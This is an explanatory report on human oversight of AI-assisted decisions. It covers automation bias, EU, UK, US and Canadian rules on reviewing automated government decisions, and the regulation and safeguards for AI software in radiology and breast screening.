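Government chatbots also depend on what users tell them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of several leading general chatbots by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that some gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A person in Scotland who doesn't mention where she lives could receive the rules for England and have no reason to doubt them.

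Pete Kowalczyk, who designs chat interfaces for the UK government, recommends that chatbots ask clarifying questions before they answer. For *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, he studied 200 real questions and answers from a system connected to GOV.UK and found that a chatbot that answers immediately can misread what a person needs. The Government Digital Service has since added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat for ambiguous queries. They should help when the chatbot detects that a query is incomplete, but it can miss incomplete queries that look clear.

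In GDS's web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks, a method that could also show whether people end up with the right answer. GDS has published the finding that the chatbot saved time, but not how many tasks people completed correctly. If it randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the ordinary website and scored what they decided to do, it could measure the benefit to citizens as directly as the Oxford researchers did. It could also include some answers it knows are wrong and record who opens the links.

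## What safeguards are governments told to use?

GOV.UK Chat leaves citizens to check its answers themselves. When a public body uses AI to help decide something about a person, an official is usually expected by law to check the output. The rules describe what that official should be able to do, but give much less detail on how the official's interface should be designed.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

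The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help public bodies decide who qualifies for benefits. It splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 covers the provider. In the July 2026 text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

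- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

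The article requires only awareness of automation bias, so a provider might argue that a sentence in the manual is enough. But awareness may have little effect on what people do. The warning in the Graz experiment did not significantly improve people's choices, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI despite a warning.

The article defines the power to override just as loosely. It does not require rejecting an output to be as easy as accepting it, so a screen that requires users to give a reason only when they reject an output could arguably comply.

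The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people who are subject to the system that it is being used, even if it only assists with the decision. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

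Article 26 does not mention time or caseloads, though "support" could include both. It also does not require the logs to show whether the official accepted or rejected each output, and an office cannot measure over-reliance without that record.

Nobody can yet study how these duties affect decisions, because they do not apply until 2027 at the earliest. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses named in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems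 used by public authorities.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

According to the European Commission, the Act's rule for chatbots has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI. The rule, as worded in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

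Such a notice may help someone who would rather speak to an official. There is less reason to expect it to make people check the answer. Citizens in the Dutch school board experiments and physicians given wrong diagnostic advice responded about equally to AI and human labels. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so the evidence is indirect.

### When confirming a score counts as an automated decision

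Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

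Regulators have rejected the idea that a single click by an employee is enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. That reading would let any organisation avoid the article. In 2019 the ICO, summarising its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, said that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

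Both parts of that test matter because routine agreement alone may only mean that the system is accurate. The organisation needs some evidence that staff assessed the outputs, and a screen like IPIC's provides none because it doesn't record why a user accepted an output.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have argued that it made no decision, and the bank could have argued that a human made the decision. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that nearly always follows a score bought from a company may still be subject to Article 22, even if a caseworker signs the letter.

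Misjudging the boundary can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade press article, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person, for example by giving them a risk score.

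The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

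These safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an office persuades the regulator that its caseworkers really make the decisions, it has fewer duties to the claimant under this part of the law, though other rights of appeal may remain. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate their staff's role in decisions.

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the main test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate fails this test. The law sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody can accept, reject or influence them, so giving staff a reject button might be enough to avoid that classification,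 even if they never use it.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to raise or lower what is required of reviewers.

The ICO consulted on new guidance between March and May 2026. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

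### Rules that governments set for their own departments

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, lists ten principles for the civil service. The fourth is to have meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook says that nobody can review every chatbot answer before the user sees it, so departments should test chatbots thoroughly before launch and check them regularly afterwards.

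Central government departments have to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In each record, the department explains what a tool does, how it fits into a decision and who reviews its output. These are descriptions of planned review, so readers can't tell from them how many errors the reviewers catch.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government amended in June 2025, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels according to how seriously its decisions could affect people. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

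In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless they grant a waiver.

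Of these rules, the American one on testing comes closest to requiring the evidence needed for oversight. But testing the software alone would only measure how often its output is wrong. To find out how often wrong outputs lead to wrong decisions, an agency has to test the software together with the officials who use it.

### Design advice from the EU's data protection supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its TechDispatch paper *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives more practical advice than any of the laws. The authority's technology staff wrote the paper, which does not set official policy or interpret the law.

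Much of the advice concerns working conditions. In Poland and Australia, staff had the formal power to override a system's outputs but could hardly use it. Counsellors in Poland's employment offices hardly ever changed a profile, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that benefit claimants had reported, and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

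For the screen and the workflow, TechDispatch recommends that organisations:

- hand control to the official early enough to think and act
- avoid colours and other details that invite hasty acceptance
- keep the display simple without leaving out necessary detail
- show how confident the system is and why it reached its result
- consider recording the official's own decision first, if the task isn't urgent
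- occasionally insert simulated errors, as airport security does with fictional weapons in X-ray images
- have a second person review critical decisions
- commission regular outside audits of how people use the system.

It also calls for the organisation to presume that a system is making decisions by itself if officials rely heavily on its recommendations, and to supervise the system accordingly.

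The paper recommends explanations but warns that they can increase over-reliance. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A simple display with a clear reason, which the paper also recommends, might have the same effect.

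A second reviewer helps little unless the two people judge separately. Suppose each official accepts half of the wrong recommendations. If they judge independently, 25% of the wrong recommendations get past both. If the second official sees the first's approvals and agrees with nine in ten of them, 45% get through. The paper explains the difference between sequential and parallel review, and notes that parallel review prevents the first judgement from influencing the second. But the laboratory study it cites in support, by Schikora, was about bribery, and found that requiring two people to decide together increased corrupt behaviour.

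In high-volume work, officials may review only a sample of decisions. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, the system is wrong in 500 of them, and caseworkers catch half of those errors. A random check of 500 decisions would find only about 12 of the 250 remaining errors. The office could then estimate that roughly 1% to 4% of its decisions are wrong, but nearly all the people affected would still have a wrong decision. An office can use sampling to detect failing oversight, but it needs appeals or better tools to correct the problem.

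The table sets the main safeguards against the evidence for them.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | Warnings about errors tested on students: more checking on some measures, no significantly better choices |
| Own decision first | TechDispatch | Yes, with the public: fewer wrong suggestions followed, but lower accuracy when the AI was right |
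| Confidence scores | TechDispatch | Yes, with radiologists: no significant gain in average accuracy |
| Explanations | TechDispatch | Yes, many times: mixed results when the AI is wrong |
| Training with examples of failure | TechDispatch | Yes, in industrial process control, where it reportedly reduced automation bias |
| Authority to override | AI Act, ICO | No known experiment; officials in Poland and Allegheny County had it only in part |
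| Enough time | TechDispatch | Time pressure tested on pathologists: no more reversals of correct judgements, but apparently larger errors |
| Second reviewer | AI Act (biometrics), TechDispatch | No known test of officials with AI advice |
| Simulated errors | TechDispatch | In use at airports; no known test with caseworkers |
| Final decision by a person | Canada | No known test of the rule itself |
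| Outside audits and published records | TechDispatch, UK | No known test of whether they improve decisions |

Researchers have mostly tested screen changes that fit into an hour-long experiment. Authority, workload and management targets are harder to vary, but the Polish and Australian cases suggest that they can make a well-designed screen irrelevant.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

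In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that governments adopt algorithms they know may be inaccurate or biased in the mistaken belief that a person will correct them. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do this. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often reject advice that was right. The policies then make things worse by helping governments justify tools they could not have defended on their merits. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision is also convenient to blame.

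Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. TechDispatch cites Green in support of public evaluation before deployment, and adds that governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of leaving reviewers to correct them.

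People do catch some errors. Allegheny County's hotline staff, for example, caught some of the faulty scores, especially those that were too low.

Green's second point holds, however, even if human checks partly work. In the sampling example, caseworkers caught half of the system's errors, but 250 people a month still received a wrong decision. If the agency had approved the system because "a human checks every case", that reasoning would have led to those 250 errors. The UK's rules show the danger in another way, since the statutory safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

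### When oversight might work

Defenders of oversight can reply that most failures happen where the official lacked something that oversight requires. TechDispatch lists four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Polish counsellors often lacked the freedom to override. Robodebt's staff had the power to override, but because of their targets, their intentions did not fit the role.

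The AI Act covers the first three conditions, at least on paper, but it can hardly regulate intentions. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre put their employer's guidelines first, which suggests that intentions matter. An official may therefore check an output carefully and still approve a discriminatory decision that suits the organisation.

The best evidence for the reply is Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, in which there were fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams had a risk score they were free to ignore. Human judgement and an algorithm can evidently work well together. But the agency learned this from a randomised trial, which is close to the kind of evidence Green wants before adoption. The trial also measured only the overall effect of having the score, so it does not show that the teams protected children by catching the score's errors.

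The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what an agency may do before it has evidence, and less about what good oversight needs. Green thinks the agency should not use the tool until it has that evidence. A defender might let the agency start if officials have time, authority and information, and if the agency tests the arrangement while using it. That is easier to accept for a tool that sorts letters than for one that can lead to detention, because wrongly sorted letters are easy to correct.

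Testing by institutions can also become a formality. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to TechDispatch, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The legal scholar Johann Laux tries to guard against this with an approach he calls institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers, too, may be biased or careless. Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, and test their oversight and publish the results. Those affected could challenge the outcome in court. Laux concedes that this would not guarantee safe systems. Nobody appears to have tested the package as a whole, though publishing test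 results would let outsiders see whether oversight was working.

### Officials who give up their discretion

In English law, an official who simply follows a score may also break the rule against fettering discretion, which requires officials to use the discretion Parliament gives them. A public body may adopt a policy to keep its decisions consistent, but the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen* (1970) that it must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

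An official also may not hand the decision to someone else. In the *Lavender* case of the same year, the housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel. His policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because, in effect, the agriculture minister had made the decision.

A caseworker who accepts every recommendation without considering the file arguably makes the same mistake, deferring to software instead of the agriculture minister. The decision could be unlawful even if the recommendation was right, because the fault is in how the official reached it. In an experiment, the same decision would count as appropriate reliance. An official who reads the file carefully and follows a wrong recommendation has over-relied on the AI, but may have exercised discretion lawfully.

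The argument applies only where the law leaves the official a choice. If a claimant meets fixed conditions for a benefit, the official has to pay it, and the only question is whether the decision was correct. An official may also lawfully give advice a great deal of weight, as long as they are open to departing from it.

It can also be hard to prove that someone never considered a case. A claimant might point to very short decision times, or to an instruction from managers not to override the system. An office that recorded staff's reasons for accepting the system's outputs, as well as for rejecting them, would have evidence to show a judge, although staff could paste the same sentence into every file.

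No known study has tested whether the prospect of a court challenge makes officials check AI advice more carefully. The closest evidence comes from the accountability experiments with pilots and students, which had mixed results.

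## What safeguards are recommended for diagnostic settings?

Software that analyses medical images usually has to satisfy a regulator before a hospital can use it on patients. The regulator mainly assesses the product, while the hospital decides when radiologists see the software's output and how much time they have to check it. Much of the advice from professional bodies and researchers is therefore for hospitals.

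### How the FDA treats imaging software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it meets four criteria. The first is that the software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A program that marks mammograms is therefore a device, regardless of its interface design.

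Many such programs fall into class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet "special controls" for their product type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) gives a recent example, software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The special controls for this software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

The FDA also publishes guidance, which tells manufacturers what it expects but does not bind them legally. The table shows the main documents.

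| Subject | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 | Which software is exempt from device rules |
| Planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 | Updates agreed with the FDA in advance |
| AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Design, evidence, labelling and maintenance |
| Human factors information | Awaiting finalisation on the fiscal 2026 list | What to submit about usability |
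| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026 | How to assess risk and monitor products |

The draft on AI-enabled devices is the most relevant to interface design. It covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In the draft, FDA asks manufacturers to describe what information users see, when they see it and how it appears on screen, and to explain the AI's performance and limitations in the labelling. FDA put the draft on the lower-priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it became a top priority for fiscal 2027.

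The final guidance on decision support deals with automation bias more directly, but mostly for software that does not analyse images. The 2022 version discussed automation bias under the third criterion, which requires software to support a clinician's decision, not dictate it. The FDA removed that discussion in 2026, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). However, the FDA now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the fourth criterion, according to National Law Review.

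That criterion concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists the information they need to do this, including a plain-language description of the software's inputs, validation and limitations, but this information helps only if clinicians have time to use it.

The change could affect radiologists who use software that writes text. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software, on the understanding that a clinician will review and finalise the draft. The main protection is then the clinician's review. In the chest imaging study by Song's team, readers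 accepted wrong LLM suggestions more often when the rationale was better written, so a fluent draft could be hard to check.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI rates risk partly by how independently a device acts and partly by how much harm could follow from relying on an incorrect output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A full assessment would also need to estimate how often clinicians will rely on incorrect outputs, which depends on the interface.

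### Does usability testing include wrong outputs?

Before they sell a device, manufacturers may have to show that people can use it safely. A usability test usually goes like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the users, their workplace and the interface.
2. It lists the mistakes users could make and the harm that could follow. A task is "critical" if getting it wrong could cause serious harm.
3. It tries early designs on a few users and changes what confuses them.
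4. It watches people carry out the critical tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The FDA's general guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users.
5. It asks participants about their mistakes, looks for causes in the design, and fixes the problems or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

This procedure does not specifically require testing with wrong AI outputs. The test should include them if the manufacturer decides that noticing a wrong output is a critical task. Otherwise, the manufacturer could use only cases where the AI is right, and test whether radiologists can find the marks, hide them and understand the score.

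Even when a test includes wrong AI outputs, 15 people are too few to measure over-reliance well. Such a test is fairly good at revealing that a mistake can happen, since a mistake that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. But a radiologist who misses a tumour the AI didn't mark might also have missed it without AI, so only a comparison with unaided reading can show how much the AI contributed.

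Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, describe reader studies as a common but expensive way for developers to show that a product is better than existing practice. The AI will probably make some errors in such a study, but the average result can hide their effect, as it did in the early evaluation of CAD. Manufacturers could report readers' results separately for the cases the AI got wrong, provided the study includes enough of them.

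In an editorial on the NHS eye-tracking study, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital similarly argue that researchers should evaluate complete diagnostic systems instead of algorithms alone, according to AuntMinnie.

### The UK regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in the UK. Brady and colleagues cite its guidance on reporting incidents, such as software missing signs of a stroke on a brain image. But someone has to notice a failure to report it, and a radiologist who agreed with the software may never find out it was wrong. MHRA and FDA officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

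### What the radiology societies advise

The statement by Brady and colleagues gives the joint position of five radiology societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists was not one of them and publishes its own guidance.

The statement recommends that hospitals judge each type of AI error by how often it happens, whether people will notice it, whether they will correct it, and how much harm it does if they don't. In the earlier screening example, the AI wrongly flags about 39 of 1,000 women and misses about two cancers. Suppose radiologists dismiss nine in ten of the false flags but find four in ten of the missed cancers, as in the NHS experiment. About four women are then recalled needlessly, and about one has a cancer that nobody finds. A hospital that counted only the AI's errors would worry mostly about the false flags.

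The statement also includes a more optimistic claim that radiologists typically identify an AI's failures in individual cases before they finalise their reports. The later NHS results give reason to doubt this for missed cancers.

The statement also advises departments not to choose a display only because radiologists like it. Many radiologists preferred marks on the image when looking for lung nodules, but in a study that Brady and colleagues cite, a minimal text display improved their performance and the marks did not. It also recommends that radiologists be able to correct the AI's results in the hospital's image archive, where other doctors may see them without knowing how accurate the AI is.

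More recent advice comes mostly from individual researchers. In March 2026, Conti and colleagues still found no specific guidelines for using AI tools in everyday breast imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) proposes a framework for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, with separate steps before, during and after using AI. One person selected the review's sources, but the review labels each recommendation as based on evidence, a formal requirement or the author's judgement.

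### Before the software goes live

Brady and colleagues recommend testing an AI on the hospital's own images before radiologists use it. The test has five steps:

1. Measure how often the AI's positive and negative results are right locally.
2. Calculate how many findings it could add to those already in radiologists' reports.
3. Collect impressive cases in which it could improve a patient's care.
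4. Group its false positives, and if possible its false negatives, by type.
5. Decide whether it is worth introducing.

Suppose a hospital has 200 reports of a collapsed lung, and the AI finds ten real cases that the reports left out. The second step gives a possible gain of 5%, but this assumes that radiologists will still find everything they found alone. If the AI misses 40 of the 200, and radiologists who use it overlook 12 of those, the hospital finds two fewer cases overall than it did without the AI.

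The third step could also encourage over-reliance. Dratsch and Kim showed participants correct AI results first to make them trust the system, and presenting impressive cases may have the same effect. Showing the AI's typical mistakes as well would give a more balanced picture.

The statement suggests limiting some tools to patients who are more likely to have the condition, so that radiologists see fewer false alarms. Suppose an AI detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 95% of other patients. If 1% of all patients have a collapsed lung, only 15% of the AI's flags are right. If 10% of inpatients have one, 67% of its flags in that group are right. Radiologists may therefore trust the AI more when it is limited to inpatients, even though the share of unflagged patients who have a collapsed lung is higher there, at about 1.2% compared with 0.1%.

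A hospital has good reason to test an AI locally, because its accuracy can vary with the scanner and the patients. The test can use old images, so it doesn't lengthen readings, although experts have to settle the disputed cases. Testing can delay the expected savings or show that there is little to gain. The hospital would also have to test its radiologists to find out how they respond to the AI.

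Taib and colleagues recommend calibrating thresholds for AI-assisted reading because readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer. This advice follows from their results, but they tested only one threshold, so they did not show that readers would do better with another.

A lower threshold might add only modest reading time. Readers took nine seconds longer on cases with at least four prompts than on cases with none. If a lower threshold added nine seconds to 10% of 50,000 examinations, the total would be 12.5 hours. False prompts could also lead to needless recalls.

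Thresholds have a larger effect on workload when they decide how many radiologists read an image. In MASAI's interim results, only women with a score of 10 had two readers, and this approach required about 46% fewer first and second readings than standard double reading. If women with scores of 8 or 9 had also had two readers, the reduction would have been about 38%. A second radiologist might have found cancers that the first missed, but nobody knows how many.

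Almost everyone recommends training. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Gommers, who led a study of radiologists' eye movements, calls education in how to interpret AI critically "key". According to TechTarget, Dratsch's team suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Training takes radiologists away from their work for a few hours but doesn't have to make each reading longer, so it reduces the savings from AI less than most other safeguards do.

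Knowing about automation bias may not protect clinicians from it, however. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes the bias as "invisible from the inside". A radiologist can know about it and still not notice that she has searched less carefully. The warning in the Graz experiment did not significantly improve students' choices, and physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. After Jabbour's experiment with biased models, the researchers warned that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An editorial added that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

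Practice with an AI's actual failures has somewhat better support, since it reportedly reduced automation bias in industrial process control. But hospitals can collect false marks much more easily than missed findings, so a course based on the cases they have might mostly teach radiologists to dismiss false marks, which the experienced readers in Kim's and Taib's studies already did well.

### While the radiologist reads

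According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team recommends that radiologists read each image and write down their impression before consulting AI. In his article on training, Pesapane calls reading first the cheapest protection against anchoring. His own experiment provides little support for the practice, because reading first barely reduced how often radiologists followed altered recommendations. The veterinary radiologists who answered first kept most of their answers but were not clearly more accurate.

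An unaided first reading probably also takes extra time, as the studies of lung nodules on CT scans suggest. Mammograms are quicker to read, but even short notes would use up some of the time AI saves. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women, with two 30-second readings each, and AI reduces the number of readings by 44.2%, as in MASAI. That saves about 368 hours. If radiologists spend five seconds recording a first impression at each remaining reading, the notes take about 78 hours, or a fifth of the time saved.

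Software could avoid most of this extra work by recording the decision that radiologists enter anyway. In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert only after they had judged an examination normal when the AI had flagged it as suspicious, so they reconsidered only a small share of cases. But they could see from the start which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, so their first readings were not fully independent of it.

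A written first impression also records when a radiologist changes their mind after seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist first suspects cancer and then clears the woman, the final report shows only that the radiologist agreed with the AI. With the first impression on record, the department can later check whether the change was right. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

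Hall advises radiologists to search just as thoroughly when the AI marks nothing. The NHS experiment shows why this matters, but nobody has shown that the advice works. Radiologists may not notice that they are searching less, or may look straight at a tumour and dismiss it. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends a consistent search pattern and a checklist, which at least give radiologists something specific to do. It proposes them for inattention in general, so their effect on AI-assisted reading is unclear.

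A full search conflicts with the time savings, because the AI marks nothing on most screening images. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 14 seconds shorter for examinations tagged as normal than for those with neither a tag nor an alert. If an instruction to search fully added 14 seconds for each of the 30,464 women with low scores in MASAI's interim results, reading would take about 118 more hours in a group where radiologists found six cancers. The extra time would be worthwhile if radiologists were missing many more cancers, but there may be few to find in such a low-risk group.

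Some AI outputs are easier to check. When software measures a fetus or a heart chamber, sonographers can see on the screen whether its measuring points lie on the right structures. Elnaeem advises them to make this brief check, and to measure again by hand if they are in doubt.

### After the reading

Pesapane also advises radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their mind. He argues that after a year, these notes would show where the AI fails in their department. His team recommends using such disagreements for teaching. The approach is sensible but largely untested, and a department has to compare the disagreements with biopsies or later scans to learn who was right.

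The notes need not take long to write. In the screening example, the AI wrongly flags about 39 of 1,000 women, so writing a ten-second note for each would take less than seven minutes in total. Reviewing the cases later takes more time, but a department could review only a sample.

Such a log leaves out cancers that both the radiologist and the AI miss. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious at first, even a written first impression would not reveal the mistake. To find these cancers, departments would also have to review those diagnosed after a normal screening result and check whether they were visible on the earlier images.

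Brady and colleagues describe another method, which automatically compares the AI's output with radiologists' final reports. This takes little staff time once it is running, but the reports are not independent of the AI. If an update makes the AI miss more cancers and radiologists overlook the same ones, agreement could stay high while detection falls.

A separate set of images with known outcomes avoids this problem. According to Hall, Clauser's editorial on the NHS study recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a set that represents its own patients, because radiologists may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. The five societies recommend checks at least once a year and after relevant changes to software or equipment.

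After an update to a commercial breast screening AI, the recall rate changed so much that the threshold needed recalibration. But in a European survey that Brady and colleagues cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. Updates may become more common, because FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows manufacturers to agree on future changes with the agency in advance.

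A radiology department needs both stored and recent mammograms to test its AI. If it runs the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored images, any difference in the results comes from the software. Recent images are needed to show the effect of a new scanner. Radiologists do not have to reread every image, so this is one of the few safeguards that barely affect reading time.

Collecting images of enough cancers is harder. If an AI detects 69 of 100 cancers, its estimated detection rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. At six cancers per 1,000 women, a screening programme would have to screen nearly 17,000 women to collect 100 cancers. Smaller hospitals could combine their images, but a problem with one hospital's scanner might not show up in the combined results.
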